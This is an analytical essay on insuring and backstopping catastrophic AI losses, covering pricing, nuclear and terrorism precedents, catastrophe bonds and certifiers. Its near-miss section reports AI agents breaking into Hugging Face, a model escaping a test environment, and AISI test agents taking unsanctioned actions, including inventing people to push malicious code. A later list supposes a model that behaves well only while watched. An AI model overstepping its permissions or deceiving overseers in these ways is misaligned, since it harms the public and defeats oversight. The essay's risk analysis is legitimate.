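| Limit | α = 1.2 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3.7 million | $4.9 million | $6.9 million |
| $50 billion | $5.4 million | $11.8 million | $39.5 million |
| None | $6 million | No upper bound | No upper bound |

An insurer that mistakes the exponent of a power-law loss distribution for 1.2 when it is 0.8 will charge about half of what it should for a policy with a $50 million limit, and about a seventh for one with a $50 billion limit. An insurer could still make this mistake with 20 recorded losses to work from, because the standard error of the estimated exponent would be about 0.2.

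Nobody has shown that catastrophic AI losses follow a Pareto distribution. Real losses also can't exceed everything people own, so the true average is finite. But if the Pareto exponent is 1 or less, that average depends mainly on the largest losses, which insurers know least about.

### What the limit leaves out

A policy limit makes the premium computable by letting the insurer ignore most of the tail of the loss distribution. To price a $50 million policy, the insurer has to estimate the chance that a loss will exceed $50 million, but it doesn't need to know by how much.

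Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a disaster that costly had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $16 billion a year.

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected payment per year | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | 0.0003 percent |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 0.0125 percent |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.125 percent |
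| $16 trillion | $16 billion | All of it |

If the same disaster would cost $160 trillion, the first three figures in the middle column would not change.

Even so, Weil and Trout both think insurers can price the part of a catastrophic loss below the limit, which is much easier than pricing the whole loss.

### Pricing without a loss history

Weil argues that an insurer can cover a catastrophic risk without knowing its exact probability, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to take the risk. It can set that price high when evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and American nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

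Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. With 100 reactors running, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

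The insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. Premiums include a charge for uncertainty, which someone inferring a failure rate from the price could mistake for part of the insurers' estimate. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may have already learned from that accident. No American power reactor has melted down since, which suggests that one in 400 was too pessimistic for later decades. Still, an insurer with money at risk did better than the official experts, which is encouraging for Weil and Trout.

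But nuclear insurers were pricing only part of the risk. American Nuclear Insurers has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, adjusted for inflation. Its record is weak evidence of whether insurers could price losses in the trillions.

Terrorism is a weaker precedent. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and the premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Companies have since built models of terrorism risk. Trout reports that underwriters have little confidence in the models but prefer them to having none.

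He concludes that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they know it exists, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. During COVID-19, for example, life insurers came through fairly well because they had planned for epidemics. Business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some insurers' exclusions didn't apply.

Researchers have already identified the main ways an AI catastrophe could happen, so an insurer could at least start with those. But an insurer that considered only those could still miss a source of losses, as cyber insurers did before the pandemic. They knew that epidemics happened but didn't expect one to raise their own claims.

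### Building a price from scenarios

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants insurers to consider AI catastrophes before they happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer that relies on past losses can price only catastrophes that have occurred. Writing scenarios lets people imagine new ones, and underwriters can then estimate their cost.

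The process has four steps:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios, including the cause of each disaster and what might have stopped it.
2. Separate underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Analysts combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly losses.
4. The teams repeat the exercise, adding new scenarios and revising old ones.

The paper argues for keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other, because a writer who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to believe it, even though every added detail makes that exact story less likely. Carpenter therefore expects the exercise to calm some fears as well as uncover new dangers.

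The paper uses a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. In this model disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. The invented figures below show how this works for a developer that would be fully liable in all three scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected loss per year | Expected payment under a $2 billion limit |
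|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 1 percent | $20 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| Fault in a widely used model | 0.5 percent | $100 billion | $500 million | $10 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.05 percent | $2 trillion | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Total | | | $1.7 billion | $31 million |

The insurer would start from $31 million and add its costs, a charge for uncertainty and a return on capital. If the underwriters were wrong about the epidemic and its true chance is 0.5 percent, the total expected loss rises from $1.7 billion to $10.7 billion, but the expected payment rises only from $31 million to $40 million. The insurer can tolerate a large error about the worst scenario, so it has less reason to correct it.

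In August 2026 Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run a yearly exercise for AI like the one it already runs for terrorism. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion.

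Insurers with at least $10 million of relevant premiums have had to take part in the American terrorism insurance exercise since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Lloyd's runs its own disaster scenarios with fewer participants. In 2023, 57 underwriting firms took part, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the American exercise in 2017.

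The terrorism exercise estimates how much a given attack would cost, but not how likely it is. Cost is easier to estimate. Insurers know which buildings they cover near a data centre, and different firms' estimates of insured American losses from a catastrophic cyberattack have been fairly close. Trout lists one of $23.8 billion from 2019 and another of $30 billion from 2023. An AI version of the exercise would improve insurers' estimates of damage, but to set a price they would also need the separate probability estimates from Carpenter's second step.

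Carpenter and his co-authors admit that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off other catastrophes, which would make its losses much harder to estimate than those of a single attack. They answer that insurers can reuse what they know about epidemics and cyberattacks not caused by AI. They also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and the United States now has a thriving market for terrorism insurance. But that market depends on a federal promise to pay most of the extreme losses, so it doesn't show that private insurers could manage the worst cases alone.

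### How far apart the probabilities lie

The two estimates for nuclear accidents differed by a factor of 50, even though engineers understood the physics of reactors well. Estimates for AI differ even more. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety that month identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, and gives the period as the next decade. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year.

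A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower figures. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.04 percent a year. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent, or about 0.005 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate is more than 200 times as high. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, so some forecasters may have changed their minds since.

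An insurer would be pricing smaller disasters, on which experts might agree more closely, but it would probably still have to choose between credible estimates, some many times higher than others. It could base its premiums on the highest estimate and risk having no customers, or on the average and risk insolvency. If insurance were mandatory, developers would have to buy it even at the higher price, but a private insurer's guess about a disputed probability would then determine how much it cost to develop frontier AI.

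### Near misses in 2026

Airlines and nuclear operators study near misses because disasters are too rare to learn from. AI insurers now have a few near misses to study too. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility, it described another incident, in which an unreleased model escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model.

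Hugging Face worked out that AI agents were behind the intrusion, but didn't at first know which model the agents used. A victim who never learns which model was involved can't sue its developer, so the developer's insurer will never receive a claim. If that happens often, premiums based on claims will be too low.

The best numbers so far come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave AI agents a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were vigilant.

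Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the true rate between about 4 and 15 percent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This small example of correlated losses makes the real uncertainty greater.

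The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking and given the agents internet access, so none had to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI isn't sure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

To get from this rate to a yearly chance of catastrophe, an insurer would need to multiply several numbers:

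Expected catastrophes per year = agent runs per year × chance of an unsanctioned attack × chance that it succeeds × chance that a success becomes a catastrophe

AISI's tests give a rough estimate of the second number under test conditions, but little evidence about the third. Even if the ten runs had been independent, finding no serious harm in any of them would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in four. The fourth number still has to be judged. For now, the near misses are more useful for deciding which precautions to require than for setting a price.

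### Do the same precautions prevent both kinds of loss?

The Hugging Face breach fits Weil's argument that precautions against insurable losses also reduce the risk of much larger ones. An insurer facing a claim for such a breach would want stronger containment and closer monitoring, which would also help if a more capable model tried to escape.

The AISI incident partly supports him. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block a running agent. An insurer worried about an ordinary lawsuit could ask a developer for the same measures. The incident also shows that containment alone isn't enough, since the agents did all this through access AISI had given them.

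Even when the same precautions reduce both insured losses and the risk of catastrophe, the insurer may ask for too few of them. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of an insured breach costing $1 billion. Basic monitoring costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent, which saves the insurer an expected $40 million a year. A better system costs another $30 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, which saves $5 million more, so the insurer doesn't ask for it. If the better system also cut the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent, it would prevent $1.6 billion a year in expected harm.

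Trout suspects that once the potential damage passes a certain level, raising it further would lead developers and insurers to do little more for safety. If he is right, the gap matters less, because the larger incentive wouldn't lead to much extra care. But that assumes few useful precautions are left to take, which seems unlikely while testers are still finding basic gaps in developers' monitoring.

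Some routes to catastrophe would bypass security, containment and the monitoring of agents almost entirely:

- A paying customer could use a model to help design a disease. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*, list an unstoppable disease designed by AI among researchers' warnings. The model might never leave the developer's servers or take any action itself. Small biological attacks are rare, so an insurer would see few claims that might lead it to demand better safeguards.
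- Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or contain the copies that other people run.
- Many banks could rely on agents built on the same model, and those agents could all sell at once in a crisis. Each might stay within its permissions while together they caused a crash.
- A government or company could use AI for mass surveillance or control, which Carpenter and colleagues include among the possible harms. The system would be doing what its operators wanted.
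- A model could behave well under observation until people trusted it with more power. Its clean record would meanwhile earn the developer a lower premium.

Weil's claim is therefore strongest for break-ins and escapes, where small incidents resemble large ones. It is weak for biological misuse, which is among the most feared catastrophes and produces hardly any small claims.

### Losses no payment can compensate

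The calculations so far treat every harm as a sum of money. That works for a burned warehouse, because the owner can use the payment to build another. It works less well for deaths, because a court can make a company pay for lost earnings and the family's grief but can't compensate the person who died. Weil notes that if an epidemic killed tens of millions of people, the courts might not function well enough to hear the claims.

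Extinction is the extreme case. If an economist values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 trillion a year, more than half of what the world economy produces. That figure leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. A government could use this calculation to argue for spending heavily on prevention, but no insurer could turn it into a premium that a developer could pay.

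An insurer would have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, even if it expected a 1 percent chance every year, because nobody would be left to file a claim and no court would be left to order payment. Its staff would have the same personal reasons as everyone else to want to prevent extinction, but the premium would not reflect them.

Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses, because no one would be left to collect damages after human extinction. The award would reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked as well as the damage it did. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a court would have to decide how close the incident came to disaster and how much the disaster would have cost. Judges would face the same disputed probabilities as insurers, and for extinction they would also have to put a monetary value on humanity.

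## Who would pay for losses beyond insurers' means

Insurers would cover only a small part of the losses from an AI catastrophe. The rest would fall on the developer, its competitors, outside investors, taxpayers or, if nobody else pays, the victims. How the law divides these losses also affects how careful developers are. Congress faced this problem with nuclear reactors in the 1950s, and most proposals for AI borrow from its solution.

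### The Price-Anderson Act

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, money for the victims of an American reactor accident comes from up to three places in turn:

1. The reactor's owner must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million for each site. The premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
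2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion.
3. Owners owe nothing above that limit. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act names no source for the money.

Reactor owners pay the nuclear industry's share as a premium, and only after an accident. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The annual limit protects the owners' finances, but victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

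Victims get legal certainty in return. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The cover includes theft and sabotage. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so there is little doubt about which policy pays.

No American nuclear accident has yet cost enough to draw on the industry's share. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the cover available at the time. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American reactor owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

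Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. It does less to deter accidents at an owner's own plant, because the company that has the accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else. If that company owned one reactor, it would contribute about 1 percent of the industry's share. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

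Critics call the limit on reactor owners' liability a subsidy, since owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Suppose each reactor has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that costs $90 billion. The limit would leave $73.7 billion unpaid, an expected cost of $737,000 a year for each reactor, or about two-thirds of the average premium. If the chance is 1 in a million, the subsidy is a tenth as large.

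The federal government has also charged nuclear plants a fee for its guarantee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely didn't lower it. The system has made the government a modest profit, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report whose lead author is Trout, of the insurer AIUC. But the government hasn't had to pay for a large accident, so the profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough.

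### Terrorism insurance in America and Britain

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the US government to sharing large terrorism losses with the victims' insurers. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can decline it. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible based on its premiums. An insurer with $3 billion of losses and a $1 billion deductible would receive $1.6 billion. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

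Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government recovers some or all of any payout from them in later years (Congressional Research Service, 2022). By March 2022 the government had never had to make a payment. About 78 percent of eligible customers bought terrorism cover in 2019, paying $3.7 billion in premiums (Webel, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, 2022).

Private insurers still depend on the US federal terrorism insurance programme. When it briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions they had already filed took effect automatically (Office of Senator Crapo, *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, 2026). Congress designed the programme to last three years, but it now runs until the end of 2027, and on 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would extend it to 2034 (APPA, a trade group for public power companies, 2026).

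Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover. Insurers own Pool Re and pay premiums into it before any attack. The Treasury guarantees that Pool Re can pay its claims and charges it for the guarantee. Since 2018 Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

| | American reactors | American terrorism programme | Pool Re |
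|---|---|---|---|
| Whose insurance pays first | The reactor owner's | The victim's | The victim's |
| Who pays above that | All reactor owners | The government, with insurers keeping a share | Pool Re's fund, then the government |
| When the industry pays for the extra protection | After an accident | After an attack, if at all | Before an attack |

The AIUC-led report calls the American terrorism insurance programme a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. The best argument for such schemes, made by Trout, is that no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so companies already have a free, unwritten guarantee. A formal scheme lets the government charge for it. That argument supports Pool Re better than the American programme, which charges nothing in advance.

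A free guarantee would also do more harm in AI than in terrorism insurance. Businesses that buy terrorism insurance are potential victims with little influence over terrorists, whereas a frontier developer helps determine how likely a disaster is. Relieving the developer of the cost would weaken the precautions that matter most.

### A $100 billion loss, layer by layer

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the one for nuclear power, in which industry would pay before the government does. CSIS reads *Underwriting the Agent Economy* as sketching about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the proportions in its sketch illustrative.

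Suppose a model causes $100 billion of damage. The developer's insurer pays $0.5 billion and a pool funded equally by five developers pays $20 billion, which leaves $79.5 billion. The liability rule determines who pays the rest. The table is for a developer with $50 billion left after the disaster, apart from its contribution to the pool.

| Who pays | Liability ends with the pool | Developer remains liable | Other developers also liable for the rest |
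|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| The developer's other assets | $0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| The other four developers | $0 | $0 | $29.5 billion |
| Government or victims | $79.5 billion | $29.5 billion | $0 |

Under the nuclear-style limit in the first column, the developer pays only its $4 billion share of the pool in compensation for the disaster. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves society $100 million a year but saves the developer only $4 million, or $54 million if the developer remains liable. Either way, the developer would have other reasons to be careful, including its share price.

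*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Unlike the pool in the nuclear model, this one would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic. In the example, the government could then have to pay as much as $99.5 billion, and competing developers would have less reason to watch each other.

Trout's 2024 plan would make developers alone strictly liable, but only up to a cap. A company can never pay more than it has, so he thought a cap well above developers' means would do no harm if they had to carry insurance, though he accepted that a cap might seem to encourage carelessness.

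That defence of the cap has weakened as developers have grown. His suggested cap of about $200 billion would not limit what a developer owed for the $100 billion loss. But after a $500 billion disaster, a company with $400 billion of assets would owe only about $200 billion, even though it could pay $400 billion.

### Making competitors share the bill

The last column of the table shows shared residual liability, which Weil suggests for losses that private insurance can't cover. In the AIUC-led report's version, the other developers pay only what would otherwise have bankrupted the one responsible. The responsible developer still has an incentive to prevent losses, because it loses everything it has before its competitors pay. The other four would each owe about $7.4 billion on top of their contributions to the pool, so each would have a reason to object if a competitor neglected safety.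 Neither proposal would help much unless the developers could also inspect each other.

A mutual could give them that power. The mutual Trout favours would inspect its members and set conditions of cover. According to the AIUC-led report, such a mutual would provide more of the money for catastrophes than ordinary insurers would. Afroze proposes AI mutuals modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have insured each other since 1855. A mutual of businesses that use AI agents could have thousands of members, which would spread small losses well, but one for frontier developers would have only a few members, and a single disaster could use up its funds.

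Those members could also run short of money at the same time. People kept buying electricity from other reactors after Three Mile Island, but an AI disaster could cut the value of every frontier developer in the same week. The AIUC-led report warns that lost confidence in AI could cause a wider market crash. Five developers that had promised $4 billion each might then struggle to raise it. Even if they could, collecting the $20 billion as slowly as the nuclear scheme allows would give victims only about $3 billion a year. Requiring developers to pay into the fund in advance would avoid both problems but would tie up their money.

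### Charging for a government guarantee

If government will end up paying for extreme losses, it could charge developers according to the risk they create. In 2024, Trout proposed a compulsory government programme that would do this. It would charge developers a fee for each large training run and, in return, take on their uninsurable liability.

A fee like this could encourage precautions more than a small insurance policy would. Suppose experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 0.2 percent, so that a fee equal to the expected loss is $1 billion. A developer would then spend $200 million on a precaution that halves the risk, because it would save $500 million in fees. In the earlier example, an insurance mandate would need about $150 billion of cover to create the same incentive.

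The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. To discourage lying, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 25 percent will say a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a certain disaster, and 40 percent say so, those 40 percent earn a reward. In theory, honesty is the best strategy as long as enough other respondents are honest. Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

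Honest experts can still be badly wrong, and forecasts of catastrophe from AI differ enormously. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unless the survey also distinguished between developers, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for the same fault.

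He would spend part of the revenue on safety research, through a system called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, though they could abuse it by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

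### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and they already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), proposes bonds for AI that would work as follows:

1. A developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond and holds the money.
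2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is like an insurance premium. A developer with a poor score on an independent safety index pays extra.
4. If an event described in the contract happens, called the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage.
5. If the trigger never occurs, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

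Victims don't have to worry about whether investors can pay, because the vehicle already has the money. The commentary calculates the coupon from the share of the money that investors expect to lose each year:

Coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The risk multiple rewards investors for bearing the risk. With an expected loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.5 percent of a $100 billion loss. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion hoped for in the commentary within years would be less than the industry pool in the example.

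The bond's price might be more useful than the money. Governments have little reliable evidence on how likely an AI disaster is, and investors would be betting their own money on an estimate. But the price combines the risk with the reward for bearing it. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5, so a 12 percent coupon could mean an expected loss anywhere from 2 to 4 percent. Governments could also use the price to judge the risk of the event in the contract, but would learn little from it about how much worse a disaster could get.

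According to the commentary, a bond that failed to sell at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bond because an AI disaster would probably hurt technology shares, so they could lose on the bond and their other holdings at once. They would also know less than the developer about its models, as the AIUC-led report points out. The report concludes that bonds can't replace the work of assessing a developer, which someone would still have to do before investors could set a price.

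The trigger is the hardest part to write. For a hurricane bond, it can be a wind speed that a weather station measures. Leung and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent measure. The commentary considers three kinds:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | It establishes who was responsible | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission | It can release money quickly | The event may not correspond to the damage |
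| AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | A careful developer shares the cost of others' mistakes |

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face might have set off the second kind of trigger without causing a catastrophe, while a customer who used a model to design a pathogen might kill many people without setting it off. As a compromise, the commentary suggests that a measured event could freeze the money until a court decided who was liable. That would keep the money available, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

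A government backstop also needs a rule for when it pays out. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, and the parties did not settle until January 2024. CSIS proposes that Congress define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event.

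### Paying for near misses

All these schemes pay out after a catastrophe. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make developers pay before a catastrophe, while they are still solvent and the courts still work.

For a developer to bear the full expected cost of the risk, the award has to be larger when near misses are rarer:

Punitive award = expected yearly cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance each year of a near miss that reaches court

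A 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster has an expected cost of $500 million a year. If a near miss for that disaster happens every other year on average, each award should be $1 billion. If it happens once in 100 years, the award should be $50 billion, which could bankrupt some developers and bring back the problem Weil is trying to solve. The method therefore suits dangers that give frequent warnings, such as models escaping from tests, better than dangers that rarely do, such as misuse of biology.

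Weil's proposal faces serious legal obstacles. Trout writes that using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A $1 billion award for a breach that did $10 million of damage would be 100 times the compensation. Courts may consider how badly the plaintiff could have been hurt, which supports the proposal somewhat, but most of the people a catastrophe would have harmed would not be plaintiffs.

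Courts would also struggle to choose the amount. If a jury thought that one in 1,000 similar breaches would lead to a $500 billion disaster, it might add $500 million, but only $5 million if it thought the odds were one in 100,000. Trout expects such estimates to vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He thinks a fee for a government guarantee would give them a clearer signal, though the odds would be just as uncertain in his survey.

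Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. Developers would get no protection for reporting them, unlike pilots who report mistakes to NASA, so courts would need a separate law requiring developers to report. And if a dangerous model escaped but hurt nobody, there might be no one who could sue.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in the 1950s in that a few large companies create most of the risk, insurers have no record of catastrophes to learn from, and the government wants the industry to grow. But the nuclear scheme also depends on several facts about reactors.

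A reactor stays in one place and has a known, licensed owner. If radiation escapes, investigators can usually find the source, and the victims mostly live in the surrounding region. A frontier model can run in many data centres at once and serve customers in many countries, and its developer loses control of the copies if it publishes the weights. After an attack, investigators might not know which model the attacker used, and therefore which insurer should pay.

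That uncertainty would make it risky for ordinary policies to exclude AI disasters the way they exclude nuclear accidents. A homeowner near a damaged reactor can claim from the nuclear insurers, but a hospital whose computers failed in a cyberattack might not be able to show that AI was involved. If its own policy excluded AI disasters, it could end up in a dispute with two insurers and receive nothing in the meantime.

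A scheme that makes everyone in an industry pay also needs authority over everyone who creates the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States, but a foreign developer could publish a dangerous model without joining an American pool. The international agreement on nuclear compensation currently adds only up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States. Under strict liability, a domestic developer might have to pay for an attack that a customer carried out with its model, as reactor owners do for sabotage. Ball's proposed immunity for customer misuse would remove that liability, and the industry pool would not pay unless Congress separately required it to.

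The comparison is therefore strongest for a model that its developer runs on its own computers, where records could show what happened, and much weaker for models with published weights.

### Protecting victims or protecting developers

A backstop protects victims without excusing the developer if the government pays the victims first and then collects what it can from the developer. In the $100 billion example, the government could pay the remaining $79.5 billion immediately and recover $50 billion of it. The developer would have as much to lose as it would without a backstop. If the law capped the developer's liability at $20.5 billion, the victims might receive the same amount, but taxpayers would bear $50 billion that the developer could have paid.

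The government could also back the victims' insurers financially, as it does for terrorism. The 500 hospitals in the earlier example could then claim on their own policies without first proving which developer was responsible. The government and the insurers could sue the developer afterwards. This would still not help uninsured victims or victims abroad.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could make the public pay for losses while developers keep the profits. Penalties can reduce that danger. The US Department of Energy agrees to pay its nuclear contractors' whole liability for an accident, up to $16.6 billion, but it can fine them for safety violations, and their staff can go to prison for knowingly breaking the rules. A government that guaranteed developers' liabilities could impose similar penalties, though it would first need safety rules specific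 enough to enforce.

The AIUC-led report argues that government can ask for more if it offers the guarantee before a disaster, including premiums, better security and more disclosure. In return, it could give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities. CSIS proposes preparing the backstop now but waiting for better data before setting its terms. It adds that if private insurance turns out to be enough, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That overlooks moral hazard, because a developer that expects the government to pay may take more risks years before any claim.

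Leung and colleagues think a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance has the weakest political prospects of the options they compare, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. The terrorism programme shows the danger of waiting for a disaster. Congress created it in the year after the September 11 attacks without requiring insurers to pay for the backstop in advance, and more than two decades later insurers still pay nothing up front.

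## Whether certifiers are independent and their tests informative

Insurers and governments that might have to pay for an AI disaster need reliable reports on how developers manage the risk. A certifier's report may be unreliable because the certifier softened its findings to keep a client or because its tests missed the danger.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Weil expects certifiers to be lenient wherever developers choose and pay them. He compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the sellers of mortgage-backed bonds paid the agencies for ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Weil thinks developers would shop among IVOs in the same way, so the competition that is supposed to produce better tests would reward leniency. A legal shield for certified developers would make this worse, because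 they would gain from the certificate even if it did not improve safety.

Research on rating agencies supports him. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a paper mainly about pollution in India, summarises two studies. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The other compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

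An invented example shows how strong the financial pressure to hide a weakness could be. An IVO earns $10 million a year from each of two developers. If it reports a serious weakness in one developer's system, there is a 30 percent chance that the developer will switch to a rival, an expected loss of $3 million a year. If it hides the weakness, there is a 2 percent chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence. It would then lose both developers' fees, so the expected loss is $400,000 a year. Reporting the weakness is more profitable than hiding it only if the chance of getting caught is above 15 percent.

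In the CSIS report, funded by Fathom, the main promoter of IVOs, Gregory Allen replies to Weil that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public licence. Connecticut's scheme and Ohio's bill also bar an IVO's staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. And an insurer that relied on an IVO's report would have a reason to notice poor work, because its own money would still be at risk.

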